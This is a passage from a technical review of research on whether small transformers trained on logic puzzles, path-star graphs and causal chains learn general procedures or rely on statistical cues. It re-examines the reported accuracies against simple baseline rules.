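If a network's accuracy drops from 95.6% to 55.2% when only the sampling changes, it has not learned the function that gives the right answers. Success is weaker evidence, because it covers only the distributions tested. The network trained on both datasets passed two quite different tests before it failed the third.

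### Cues that come with the task

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to cues inherent in the task, such as the tendency of puzzles with many rules to have the answer True. Among their rule-priority puzzles with exactly 80 rules, 92.7% had that answer. Label-priority and uniformly sampled puzzles showed the same tendency, but its exact shape differed, which would explain why a network that relied on it did badly when the sampling changed.

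Adding an edge to a directed graph can create a directed path but never remove one, just as adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable. If the conditioning set stays fixed, adding an edge can also connect two d-separated variables but never separate two connected ones. The number of edges will therefore carry some information about the answer unless the dataset is designed to prevent it.

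The average length of the rules is a less obvious cue. It also predicts the answer, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Cues can also combine, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that many are too complicated for a person to think of.

To test the effect of the rule count, the researchers removed its correlation with the answer. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles until half the answers were True, while keeping the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset the same. At depth 6, a network trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on label-priority puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original network. The original network scored 88.3% on the balanced puzzles, down from 95.5% on ordinary rule-priority ones.

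Zhang and colleagues conclude that only reliance on the rule count can explain that drop. This is slightly too strong, because the balanced puzzles were harder even for the network trained on them, which scored 94.4% on them and 97.0% on ordinary ones. But that 2.6-point loss was much smaller than the original network's 7.2, so the rule count probably accounts for a good part of the difference. Balancing the rule count left most of the failure on label-priority puzzles in place.

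### Whether anyone can remove all the cues

Balancing a dataset by discarding puzzles takes a lot of extra sampling. If a share p of the puzzles in a group have the answer True, and p is above one half, a balanced set can keep at most all the False puzzles and an equal number of True ones. That is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the group, so the sampler has to draw 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles as it keeps.

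Balancing the answers takes many more draws when several cues agree. Among rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer True, and balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many draws. Fixing the average rule length as well raises the proportion of True answers to 97.5% and the number of draws to 20 times as many. Fixing the number of rules too raises these to 99.1% and about 56 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues together is computationally infeasible. Even when balancing for the rule count alone, they stopped at 80 rules, which took 5.6 million draws, because going up to 110 would have taken ten times as many.

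These figures measure the work required by one method, drawing random puzzles and discarding most of them. A designer can also balance the task from the start, as Abbe and colleagues did for edge counts and degrees in the cycle task, but such a task covers only a tiny fraction of possible graphs.

No dataset can remove every cue, because a long enough list of a puzzle's properties identifies that puzzle. Each puzzle has only one right answer, so some combination of properties always predicts the answer. A dataset can at best remove the cues that are easier to learn than the correct rule. The number of such cues has to be found empirically, and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the computation required to remove cues does not give that number.

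### Edited puzzles, written derivations and more layers

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same puzzles and sampling methods. They trained small transformers only on rule-priority puzzles and tested them on label-priority puzzles and on the modified version that the 2022 network had failed on. Most of their networks had no MLPs. Extra input vectors marked each token as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, which made the puzzles easier to parse.

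Vompa and Tammet also found a cue in how the earlier work measured depth. For unprovable statements, Zhang and colleagues counted steps backwards from the query. Puzzles balanced by this measure still differ in how many forward passes they need before no new conclusions appear, and unprovable ones tend to need few. Vompa and Tammet therefore balanced the unprovable puzzles by forward passes, so their scores at a given depth are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 2022 scores.

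They made three changes to training:

- They edited puzzles to reverse the answer. To make a query provable, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. To make it unprovable, they removed rules or facts until the proof broke and usually put harmless ones in their place. The two versions have nearly the same counts but opposite answers.
- They let every position in the puzzle attend to every other, instead of only to earlier ones.
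- They trained the network to produce both a bare answer and a written forward-chaining derivation. Neither output could draw on the other, so the network could not copy the bare answer from the derivation.

The editing weakened ten cues at once in the rule-priority data. The correlation between the answer and the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019. For the strongest cue, the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion, the correlation fell from 0.486 to 0.131. Editing enough puzzles for a whole training run took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores. Zhang and colleagues had needed 20 hours on 40 cores to balance a single cue, so editing avoids much of the computation they described. Editing does not remove every cue, and Vompa and Tammet note that a network might learn to recognise edited puzzles and apply the old correlations to the rest.

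With none of the three changes, an eight-layer network that gave only answers scored 87.9% on rule-priority puzzles and 56.8% on label-priority ones, averaged over depths 0 to 6. This is much the same failure as in 2022. Editing the puzzles without making the other two changes cut the rule-priority score to 55.7%. The network had depended on the cues that the editing removed, and it could learn little without them. Abbe and colleagues' networks had the same trouble with the larger cycle tasks.

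All three changes together raised the label-priority score to 85.7%. Adding layers raised it to 96.6% with 16 layers, 99.3% with 24 and 100.0% (after rounding) with 128. On the modified label-priority puzzles, 24 layers were enough to reach 100.0%. The derivations were essential to this improvement, since accuracy on label-priority puzzles without them was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

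Accuracy on a resampled test can still mislead if a cue works the same way under both sampling methods. In Vompa and Tammet's data, the ratio of rules to facts has a correlation of −0.139 with a True answer in rule-priority puzzles and 0.437 in label-priority ones, so a network that relied on it would do badly after the switch. The number of rules correlates positively with a True answer in both, so a network could still benefit from using it. But none of the ten cues comes close to determining the answer, so a score that rounds to 100% cannot rest on them alone.

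The evidence for a structural solution is strong on three distributions within SimpleLogic's original limits, but it does not extend to larger puzzles. The 128-layer network scored 93.2% on label-priority puzzles that needed 7 to 12 steps, and 78.0% when these puzzles could also have up to 60 statements.

Vompa and Tammet also estimated the network's leading answer at every layer. In an eight-layer network, when every rule had one condition, making the puzzle a path query, the answer settled after about log₂(n) layers, where n is the number of steps in the puzzle. This would be expected if the network joined short chains into longer ones, as in repeated squaring. With three conditions per rule, the answer settled after about n layers, which fits forward chaining. These estimates are correlational and do not establish which procedure the network used. Vompa and Tammet cannot explain why reliable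 answers to six-step puzzles took 24 layers or more, when the hand-built BERT needs only eight.

Results from one variant suggested that a model can still use shortcuts after learning a procedure that generalises. The variant applied a single layer eight times and, with an MLP included, scored 95.9% on label-priority puzzles. Its answers to label-priority puzzles of depth 6 took at least six passes to settle, but on rule-priority puzzles of the same depth they often settled sooner, before forward chaining could have finished.

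The 2022 result therefore holds for networks trained only on puzzles and answers. Vompa and Tammet reproduced the failure, and their best score on label-priority puzzles without derivations was the 65.6% above. But they prevented the failure by combining weaker cues, intermediate steps shown to the network and more layers, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that a network trained on one distribution always fails on others.

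### How a correct answer can get in the way

The SimpleLogic networks did well until the sampling changed, but networks trained on the path-star task fail even on new problems from their training distribution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task, which puts the graph in the prompt, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They argue that the usual way of training a language model causes the failure.

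Take a star with two branches, S→A→B→C and S→D→E→F. The prompt lists the edges in random order (E→F, S→A, B→C, S→D, A→B, D→E) and asks for the path from S to F. The correct output is S, D, E, F. During training, the network predicts each node after receiving all the correct nodes before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. This practice, called teacher-forcing, turns the problem into three separate predictions:

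| Nodes supplied | Node to predict | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| S | D | Trace back from F to E, then from E to D |
| S, D | E | Find the edge that starts at D and copy its other end |
| S, D, E | F | Find the edge that starts at E and copy its other end |

Only the first prediction depends on the destination. Each of the other two needs a single edge lookup, which is easy to learn and works equally well on the wrong branch. A network that has learned only this lookup will choose A or D at random and then follow that branch correctly, so half of its answers will be complete paths to the wrong leaf.

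The lookup is right whenever the preceding node is right, so it is not a shortcut in the usual sense. But it is enough to predict the later nodes, which provide most of the training signal, so only the first node still trains the network to trace a whole branch.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this remaining signal may be too weak. Suppose finding the first node takes l steps and the network could use any of c operations at each step. One wrong step generally leads to an unrelated node, so a procedure with a single mistake scores no better than one that is wrong throughout. Training may then have to search through c^l combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. This estimate assumes the steps are unrelated, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only c possibilities to try. Tracing a path does repeat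 one operation, so the argument does not prove that the task is hard to learn.

Their experimental results matched this account's predictions. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, on 200,000 graphs each. All the graphs in an experiment had the same shape, but node names and edge order changed from graph to graph. Accuracy on new graphs was 48.5–49.8% with two branches of four edges, 19.1–20.2% with five such branches and 8.1–10.3% with ten. These figures are close to one divided by the number of branches, the accuracy expected from choosing the first step at random.

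When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed its branch to the end in 96% to 100% of cases. The exception was a star with 20 branches, where the networks struggled to fit even the training graphs. The low scores therefore came from choosing the first node, not from errors that built up along the path.

### Changing what the network predicts

When the output is reversed, the network starts from F and outputs E, then D, then S, with only one possible edge at each step. The two transformers scored at least 99.6% on stars with up to ten branches, and Mamba scored at least 96.2%. This confirms that all three networks could follow edges, but the reversed task doesn't require them to look ahead.

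In another fix, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the order of the nodes but replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token during training, so that the network had to work out every node from the graph and the question. With branches of four edges, GPT-2 Large reached 99.0% on graphs with five branches and 97.8% on graphs with ten. It scored zero with two branches of 19 edges and with 20 branches of four edges. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest star, and Mamba succeeded on none.

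Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it were working backwards from the destination. This is better evidence of a structural solution than the reversed task gives, because the network had to know the whole branch before producing the first node. The evidence is still limited to new graphs of the same shape as the training graphs.

Removing the later nodes from the output did not help. When GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, it scored 50.2% with two branches and 18.9% with five. The first node is therefore hard to learn when it is the only training target, even without the lookup. Adding the later nodes as targets can help only if the network has to trace the branch to predict them.

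### Expressing the task and learning it

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, asked whether transformers fail the task because they cannot compute the solution. The paper uses programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a working program proves that some transformer can do the task. One program handles shuffled edges in a decoder-only transformer, the type used in most language models, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. It is more complicated than the programs for transformers without that restriction, because an edge may come before or after the one it connects to. An inability to compute the solution therefore does not explain the failure, although the restriction may make the solution harder to find.

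Training decoder-only networks succeeded in none of 11 runs when the edges were shuffled, whether there were two, three, four or five branches. It succeeded in every run when the question came before the graph and each branch's edges stayed together in order. This success is weak evidence that the networks learned to follow paths, because in this layout the first node is always a fixed number of places before the destination.

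An encoder-only network, in which every position can attend to every other, learned the task with shuffled edges. In its best setting, it succeeded in all runs with two, three and five branches and in 91% of runs with four. Its training data included the same graph several times with different destinations. Without this repetition, a training set will almost never contain the same named graph twice, because even a nine-node star with names drawn from 100 has more than 10^18 possible combinations of names and destination. A network can then memorise the answers using chance associations between names.

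In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund found several ways to train decoder-only networks on the task. The experiments used freshly generated graphs throughout training, placed the question first and used only as many names as there were nodes. Ordinary training still failed under these conditions, even on nine-node graphs. Each of the following changes led to success on small stars:

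- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes or replacing them with random ones
- requiring the network, at each step, to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-stars
- asking for the path to any node on a branch, and not only to its last
- mixing branches of different lengths

Frydenlund argues that these all help because they provide smaller versions of the same problem. In the two-branch example, a question about the path to E requires tracing back one edge to find D, and a question about F requires tracing back two. A network can learn the first and build on it to learn the second. Abbe and colleagues' networks benefited similarly from smaller cycles. Frydenlund gives the same reason for the better results of Saparov and colleagues, who trained on more varied graphs.

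Networks learned to choose the right branch when training asked about other nodes and mixed lengths, even though these changes leave the lookup fully available. The lookup alone therefore cannot make the task unlearnable. This weakens Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that next-token prediction is unsuited to planning, though their result for the original task still holds.

The successes are also fragile. None of the methods kept working as the branches grew in number or length, and the tests went no further than five branches and 15 nodes per branch. When Frydenlund asked about arbitrary nodes under conditions closer to the original ones, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. An experimenter who ran the method once would probably have concluded that it does not work, and another research group had reported that it failed.

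### What the written steps contain

Derivations were decisive for Vompa and Tammet's networks, but writing out extra steps does not always help. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, networks had to write down the first and last node of every branch, in pairs, before giving the path. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The networks identified both sets of nodes and put one set in order, but could not pair the first nodes with the last. Pairing them involves no choice, only following edges, and the written steps skipped all the edges in between. Frydenlund takes this as a sign that the hard part of the task is reconstructing the branch, not planning.

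In the 2025 paper *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues trained transformers on two kinds of written solution to shortest-path problems. Some transformers learned from an efficient procedure that reuses earlier results, and others from longer solutions that explored paths and backtracked. With the same total amount of training text, the transformers trained on the longer, inefficient solutions did better on new graphs. Padding the solutions with arbitrary repetition did not help, so length was not the reason. The networks were more confident about each next token in the longer solutions, which suggests that small, predictable steps are easier to learn even when there are more of them.

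## Training on small causal chains and testing on larger graphs

Vompa and Tammet's networks needed written derivations to generalise across logic puzzles. Vashishtha and colleagues gave their network only Yes and No answers, and tested whether it could learn transitivity from short chains of causes and apply it to larger graphs. They trained a small transformer on single lines of three to six nodes, then tested it on lines of up to 15 nodes and on graphs with branches. In the abstract in the 2025 conference proceedings, they claim that the network "can generalize well to new kinds of graphs" and performs as well as or better than much larger language models.

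The first version of the paper dates from July 2024. A revised version has new figures for the same tests and adds experiments on d-separation and on a pretrained language model. The figures here come from the revised version unless the first version is named.

### Premises, hypotheses and labels

Each training example has a premise that lists all the edges of a graph as sentences, a hypothesis that is a question about two of the graph's nodes, and a label that is Yes or No. In one example, the premise is "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G.", the hypothesis is "Does G cause iqB?" and the label is No. Node names are random strings of one to three letters and digits. The network reads them one character at a time, so it can process names that did not appear in training.

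Some of the graphs are forward chains, in which every arrow points to the next node in the line. The others are flipped chains, in which each arrow has an even chance of pointing backwards. Flipping creates forks and colliders, such as the collider "X causes Y. Z causes Y." In both kinds, the sentences describe the arrows in order from one end of the line to the other.

Vashishtha and colleagues compared three training sets of about 175,000 examples each, with equal numbers of Yes and No labels:

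- OCC ("only causal chains") has forward chains alone.
- TS1 has 101,000 examples from forward chains and 73,000 from flipped ones.
- TS2 has 132,000 from forward chains and 42,000 from flipped ones.

The network is a GPT-2-style model with 67 million parameters and 12 layers. It starts from random weights, so it has had no earlier training on the task. Training runs for 100 epochs and computes the loss only on the label. Twelve layers should be enough, since four rounds of repeated squaring would cover the 14 edges of the longest test chain.

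The researchers also varied how the network receives word order. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to each position's vector, and learned encoding adds a vector that training adjusts. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are. The researchers also tested networks with no encoding, which can still work out some of the order because each position can draw only on earlier ones.

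### Results by graph size

Each test differs from the training data in graph length, name length (8 to 10 characters instead of 1 to 3), the direction of all the arrows, sentence order, or graph shape. The branched graphs are random, with a fixed ratio of edges to nodes called the branching factor. A line of six nodes has a ratio of 0.83, and the branched test graphs have 1.4 or 2.

Vashishtha and colleagues single out rotary encoding as the best for generalisation. The network trained on TS2 with that encoding had these accuracies, in per cent:

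| Test | 3 nodes | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains | – | – | – | – | 99 | 98 | 90 | 85 | 87 | 78 |
| Flipped chains, sentences in order | – | – | – | – | 97 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 71 |
| Forward chains, longer names | 51 | 48 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Fully reversed chains | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
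| Flipped chains, sentences shuffled | 100 | 95 | 89 | 86 | 82 | 79 | 76 | – | – | – |
| Branched, factor 1.4 | – | – | 88 | – | – | 79 | – | 72 | 68 | – |
| Branched, factor 2 | – | – | 81 | – | – | 74 | – | 70 | 68 | – |

The network did well on reversed chains and on lines slightly longer than those in training. But its accuracy on branched graphs fell by 20 points between 5 and 12 nodes, and with longer names it did no better than guessing, even on three-node chains. The failure on longer names is serious because names are irrelevant to the answer, but it is specific to the encoding. With no position encoding, the TS2 network scored 100% on three-node chains with long names and 69% on nine-node ones, and the TS1 network scored 100% and 88%, though no single network passed every test.

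Vashishtha and colleagues compare their networks with guessing and with three language models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Phi-3. On 12-node graphs with a branching factor of 1.4, their small network scored 68%, which they describe as far better than the 50% expected from guessing. All three language models scored higher, with GPT-4 at 86%, Phi-3 at 80% and Gemini Pro at 71%. The small network was ahead of Gemini Pro and Phi-3 at five nodes but behind both at ten. GPT-4 reached 93% on the 12-node graphs when its prompt included a few solved examples.

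The claim of matching larger models therefore holds for some tests and sizes. The larger models also had no training on this task and had to answer Yes or No without writing out any steps.

A network that doesn't follow paths can still score well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is more useful to compare a network's score with that of a simple rule.

### Which name appears first

The rule "answer Yes if the first node in the question appears before the second" is always right on forward chains of any length, so accuracy on longer chains cannot show that a network follows edges.

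The first-appearance rule was enough for the networks trained only on forward chains, and it still works in the tests with longer chains and with long names. Without position encoding, the OCC network scored 99% on forward chains of 7 nodes and 87% on chains of 15, higher than any network trained on flipped chains at that length. It also had the highest score, 93%, on nine-node chains with long names.

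The rule fails on reversed chains. A reversed four-node chain reads "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C.", so the names first appear in the order B, A, C, D. D causes A, but the rule gives the wrong answer because D appears after A. The rule gets only the two questions about A and B right, because "B causes A" puts the cause first. A chain of n nodes has n(n − 1) possible questions, so the rule's accuracy on a reversed chain is 2/(n(n − 1)).

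| Fully reversed chains | 3 nodes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-appearance rule | 33% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| OCC network, first version of the paper | 33% | 18% | 10% | 9% |

The match is very close. Vashishtha and colleagues present these scores as a failure to generalise that shows the value of flipped edges in training. The scores also show that a network scoring 9% is applying some definite rule that usually gives the wrong answer, since a network that was guessing would score about 50%.

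The same rule also explains much of this network's performance on flipped chains with shuffled sentences. If every orientation and sentence order is equally likely and half the answers are Yes, the rule scores 67%, 62%, 60% and 58% on three to six nodes. The network scored 69%, 62%, 57% and 54%. In the revised version, the reversed-chain scores rose to 41%, 24%, 18% and 13%, which fit the rule less closely but are still far below guessing.

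### Why flipped edges helped

The first-appearance rule loses most of its usefulness on flipped chains. With the sentences in order, it answers 67% of questions correctly on flipped chains of three nodes and only 54% on flipped chains of six. A network trained on a mixture has to use the direction of the arrows. The TS1 and TS2 networks did, which is why nearly all of them scored above 90% on reversed chains of every size.

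The reversal test was mild for these networks, though. Random flipping sometimes reverses every arrow in a chain, so TS1 contains about 12,000 fully reversed chains. In the first version, Vashishtha and colleagues removed these chains and retrained the network for this test. But the remaining data still included chains with all arrows but one reversed, from which a network could learn to handle runs of reversed arrows.

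Flipping also makes paths short. In a flipped chain, the probability of a directed path from one node to another d edges away is 1/2^d. In a six-node flipped chain, about 87% of the Yes answers involve a path of only one or two edges. Vashishtha and colleagues explain similarly why all the position encodings did well on flipped chains. They also suspect that too much flipping harms training, since TS1 has more flipped chains than TS2 but often did worse in the first version. The revised figures support this less clearly. On 12-node branched graphs, for example, the TS1 network with rotary encoding scored 71%, against 68% for its TS2 counterpart.

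### Looking only at the two ends

Short paths favour another shortcut, which is to answer Yes if the source has an outgoing edge and the target has an incoming one. Abbe and colleagues found this degree rule in their network. Its only mistakes are answering Yes when the correct answer is No.

A four-node chain is small enough to check completely. Its three arrows can point in eight combinations, and each combination allows 12 ordered questions, which makes 96 in all. The following count is this report's own calculation:

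| Graph | Questions whose answer is Yes | Yes answers from the rule | The rule's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C→D | 6 | 7 | C to B |
| A→B→C←D | 4 | 5 | D to B |
| A→B←C→D | 3 | 4 | A to D |
| A→B←C←D | 4 | 5 | A to C |
| A←B→C→D | 4 | 5 | C to A |
| A←B→C←D | 3 | 4 | D to A |
| A←B←C→D | 4 | 5 | B to D |
| A←B←C←D | 6 | 7 | B to C |
| All eight | 34 | 42 | 8 mistakes |

The rule answers 88 of the 96 questions correctly, or about 92%. It gets all 34 Yes questions right and 54 of the 62 No questions. These tests have equal numbers of Yes and No questions, so the rule's expected score on them is 94%.

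The same calculation for other sizes gives 100% on three nodes, then 94%, 89%, 86%, 84%, 82% and 81% on four to nine. On flipped chains of the same sizes with shuffled sentences, the TS2 network with rotary encoding scored 100%, 95%, 89%, 86%, 82%, 79% and 76%. The network's scores are within about a point of the rule's up to six nodes and lower than the rule's after that.

Matching averages do not prove that the network uses this rule, because a network that followed paths but made a growing number of mistakes could produce similar scores. Telling them apart would require the individual answers, since under the degree rule the mistakes would be false Yeses on particular questions, such as whether A causes D in A→B←C→D. But the averages do show that nothing in this test requires looking at more than the two ends.

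On graphs with a branching factor of 1.4, the rule scores about 89% at 5 nodes, 86% at 8 and 84% at 12, if the graphs are random and half the answers are Yes. The network scored 88%, 79% and 68%, no better than the rule at any size. GPT-4, with examples in its prompt, scored 97%, 93% and 93%, so it is possible to beat the rule on this test.

### Two edges are nearly enough

When the sentences were in order, the TS2 network scored 97% on flipped chains of seven nodes. The degree rule gets only 84% on these chains, so the network must have used more than that rule. It could have reached that score without using the whole path, however, because the order of the sentences shows which side of the source the target is on.

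Suppose a rule answers Yes when the first and last edges between the source and the target both point toward the target, and No otherwise. The rule is always right for nodes one or two steps apart, because those edges make up the entire path. It is also right on every chain whose edges all point the same way. It fails only when the first and last edges point toward the target but an edge between them points back.

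The rule rarely fails on small graphs. It gets only two of the 96 questions in the four-node count wrong: A to D in A→B←C→D, and D to A in its mirror image. On flipped chains of six nodes, the rule is right about 96% of the time when half the answers are Yes. Three quarters of TS2 consists of forward chains, on which the rule makes no mistakes, so it gets roughly 99% of the training examples right. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to check the middle of a path.

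The three rules do well on different tests, as these percentage scores show. A dash means that the rule is not well defined for that test or that its score depends on the order of the sentences.

| Test | Nodes | First appearance | Two ends | Two facing edges | TS2 network, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains | 7 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 99 |
| Forward chains | 15 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 78 |
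| Forward chains, longer names | 9 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 48 |
| Reversed chains | 3 | 33 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Reversed chains | 6 | 7 | 80 | 100 | 98 |
| Flipped, in order | 7 | 53 | 84 | 95 | 97 |
| Flipped, in order | 15 | 51 | 77 | 91 | 71 |
| Flipped, shuffled | 6 | 58 | 86 | – | 86 |
| Flipped, shuffled | 9 | 57 | 81 | – | 76 |
| Branched, factor 1.4 | 5 | – | 89 | – | 88 |
| Branched, factor 1.4 | 12 | – | 84 | – | 68 |

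The network beats the best of these rules only on seven-node flipped chains, by two points. This is some evidence that the network took more than two edges into account, but the lead is small and is gone at nine nodes.

Shuffling the sentences gives clearer evidence, because it changes the text without changing the graph. When the sentences were shuffled, the TS2 network's accuracy on flipped chains fell from 97% to 82% at seven nodes and from 89% to 76% at nine. Shuffling would not affect a procedure that looked up each edge by the name of its starting node. The network evidently relied on the sentences' positions, which are a regularity of the training data and not part of the rule for causes.

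### d-separation on chains and branched graphs

For d-separation, Vashishtha and colleagues kept the premises from TS2 and changed the questions. Each question asks whether a conditioning set drawn from the other nodes d-separates two given nodes. There are many more such questions than path queries. A six-node chain allows 30 ordered path queries but 240 d-separation questions, because each of its 15 pairs of nodes can be combined with 16 conditioning sets. The researchers sampled 175,000 examples from all the possibilities.

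On longer flipped chains, the network with rotary encoding scored between 91% and 96% at 7 to 10 nodes, then dropped to 70% at 11 nodes and 58% at 14. GPT-4 scored between 50% and 64% throughout.

Branched graphs were much harder. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a branching factor of 1.4, including results for Llama, an open language model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the same kind of data:

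| Model | 5 nodes | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, rotary encoding | 70 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Small network, learned encoding | 67 | 61 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 47 | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 80 | 74 | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 54 | 62 | 52 |

On branched graphs with 12 nodes, the network with rotary encoding scored two points above 50%, and learned encoding did better than rotary from eight nodes upwards. These results don't fit Vashishtha and colleagues' statements that the small networks perform much better than guessing and that rotary encoding works best. They are also hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of good generalisation to branched graphs "on both tasks".

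The training graphs help explain the drop, because they leave out two parts of the definition of d-separation. The first is that every path between two nodes has to be blocked. A line has only one path between any two nodes, so a network could learn either "every path is blocked" or "some path is blocked" and get the same answers. In a branched graph, one path may be blocked while another is open, and the second rule then gives the wrong answer.

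The other missing part concerns colliders. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider opens the path, as with the slippery pavement in the sprinkler example. A node in a line has at most two edges, and a collider needs both to point inwards, so it can have no descendants. More examples of this kind could not have taught the network this part of the rule.

Training only on chains omits less of what a network needs for path queries than for d-separation. A branched graph may contain several routes between two nodes, but one directed path is enough for a Yes, and each route works like a path in a chain. For d-separation, the network has to check every route and, at each collider, also search for descendants off the route. The longer flipped chains test neither ability, so the scores above 90% on them could come from a rule that works only on chains.

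A simple rule, answering No if the two nodes share an edge and Yes otherwise, also does well on branched d-separation. No conditioning set can separate two nodes joined by an edge, so the rule gets every Yes question right. It also gets the No questions right when the nodes share an edge. If the test draws pairs at random and then selects equal numbers of Yes and No questions, pairs with an edge are at least as common among the No questions as among all pairs drawn. The rule therefore scores at least 50% plus half the share of pairs that had an edge before balancing.

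A five-node graph with a factor of 1.4 has seven edges among its ten pairs of nodes, so the rule scores at least 85%. For graphs with 8, 10 and 12 nodes, the minimum is about 70%, 66% and 63%. The small rotary network scored below the minimum at every size. The fine-tuned Llama scored below it on five-node graphs and four to six points above it on the larger ones, but the rule's actual scores could be higher than these minimums. Since the rule ignores the conditioning set, Llama's results do not establish that it had learned to use one.

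### Fine-tuned Llama on CLEAR

Vashishtha and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Llama on other researchers' benchmarks. One was *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 kinds of task, including d-separation, on graphs of four to nine nodes. Unlike the training data, it writes edges as "C->V" instead of "C causes V", and some questions offer a choice of four conditioning sets.

In the paper's text, accuracy on the Yes/No questions rises from 30% to 70%, but in its results table it rises from 60% to 70%. The table is probably right, because the paper's discussion presents the multiple-choice gain as the main result and the Yes/No gain as a further improvement, which would be odd if Yes/No accuracy had more than doubled. Multiple-choice accuracy rises from 33% to 50% in both the text and the table.

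These percentages are based on very few questions. CLEAR has 30 Yes/No questions on d-separation and 30 multiple-choice ones. The rise from 60% to 70% on the Yes/No questions is from 18 correct answers to 21, and the rise from 33% to 50% on the multiple-choice questions is from 10 to 15. GPT-4 answered 19 of the Yes/No questions and 11 of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

Even if fine-tuning spoiled no answer that had been correct before, the Yes/No gain comes from only three changed answers, all of them corrections. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would help one time in eight. For the multiple-choice questions, all five changes would help one time in 32. The multiple-choice result is therefore suggestive, and the Yes/No result is close to no evidence. Vashishtha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the model applies d-separation and does not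 rely on spurious associations.

CLEAR also has 60 questions that ask the model to find a separating set itself. Results on these would have been a useful check, but Vashishtha and colleagues report none. Chen and colleagues found that all six models they tested did much better on Yes/No questions than on open ones across the benchmark, and they warn that a test limited to a few question types can exaggerate how well a model understands graphs.

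### Fine-tuned Llama on Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the other benchmark, Corr2Cause. Each problem lists which variables are correlated or independent, and the solver must decide whether a causal claim follows. The graph is not given, so the solver has to infer which graphs fit these relations.

About 15% of the test answers are Yes, so always answering No gives 85% accuracy. The researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's Yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true Yes cases that it finds). Always answering Yes gives an F1 of 0.26. The last column below, calculated from the reported precision and recall, averages the accuracy on Yes cases and the accuracy on No cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

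| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Average of Yes and No accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 67% | 49% |
| Llama fine-tuned on d-separation | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 70% | 51% |
| Llama fine-tuned on transitivity | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 64% | 58% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that training on transitivity doubled their model's F1, from 0.18 to 0.37. The starting score was worse than always answering Yes would give. The gain is still a real improvement, because answering Yes more often at random would give a precision of about 0.15, and the trained model reached 0.28. It also beat the best untuned model that Jin and colleagues tested, which had an F1 of 0.33.

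It is less clear what the model had learned. Corr2Cause requires inferring graphs from independence relations, which is what d-separation is for, yet training on d-separation barely helped. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that training on transitivity helped more because many of the benchmark's claims concern direct and indirect causes. The comparison is also uneven because the transitivity model had 300,000 training examples and the d-separation model had 175,000. The trained rule cannot solve Corr2Cause alone, so an improvement might come from the rule, but it might equally come from more practice at giving Yes/No answers about sentences with abstract names.

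In the first version of the paper, Vashishtha and colleagues ran a different experiment on this benchmark. They trained the small network directly on Corr2Cause problems with three and four variables and tested it on problems with five. It scored 64% on a balanced test, against 58% for GPT-4 and 52% for both Gemini Pro and Phi-3. This experiment tests generalisation to larger problems within one task. It does not test whether training on transitivity carries over to another task.

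### How stable the results are

Both versions of the paper report the same settings, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. For the TS2 network without position encoding, accuracy on forward chains of 13 nodes fell from 96% in the first version to 71% in the revised one, and accuracy on chains of 15 nodes fell from 85% to 66%. The revised text still gives the old figure of 85% for the longest chains, although its table has 66%. The tables give one score per setting and no range over repeated runs, so differences of a few points between training sets or encodings are weak evidence of a real difference.

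The chains-only networks' sharp drop in accuracy on reversed chains is better supported, since it appears in both versions and with two different encodings. Flipped edges also helped in both versions and with both encodings, raising accuracy on six-node reversed chains from 20% or less to above 90% each time.

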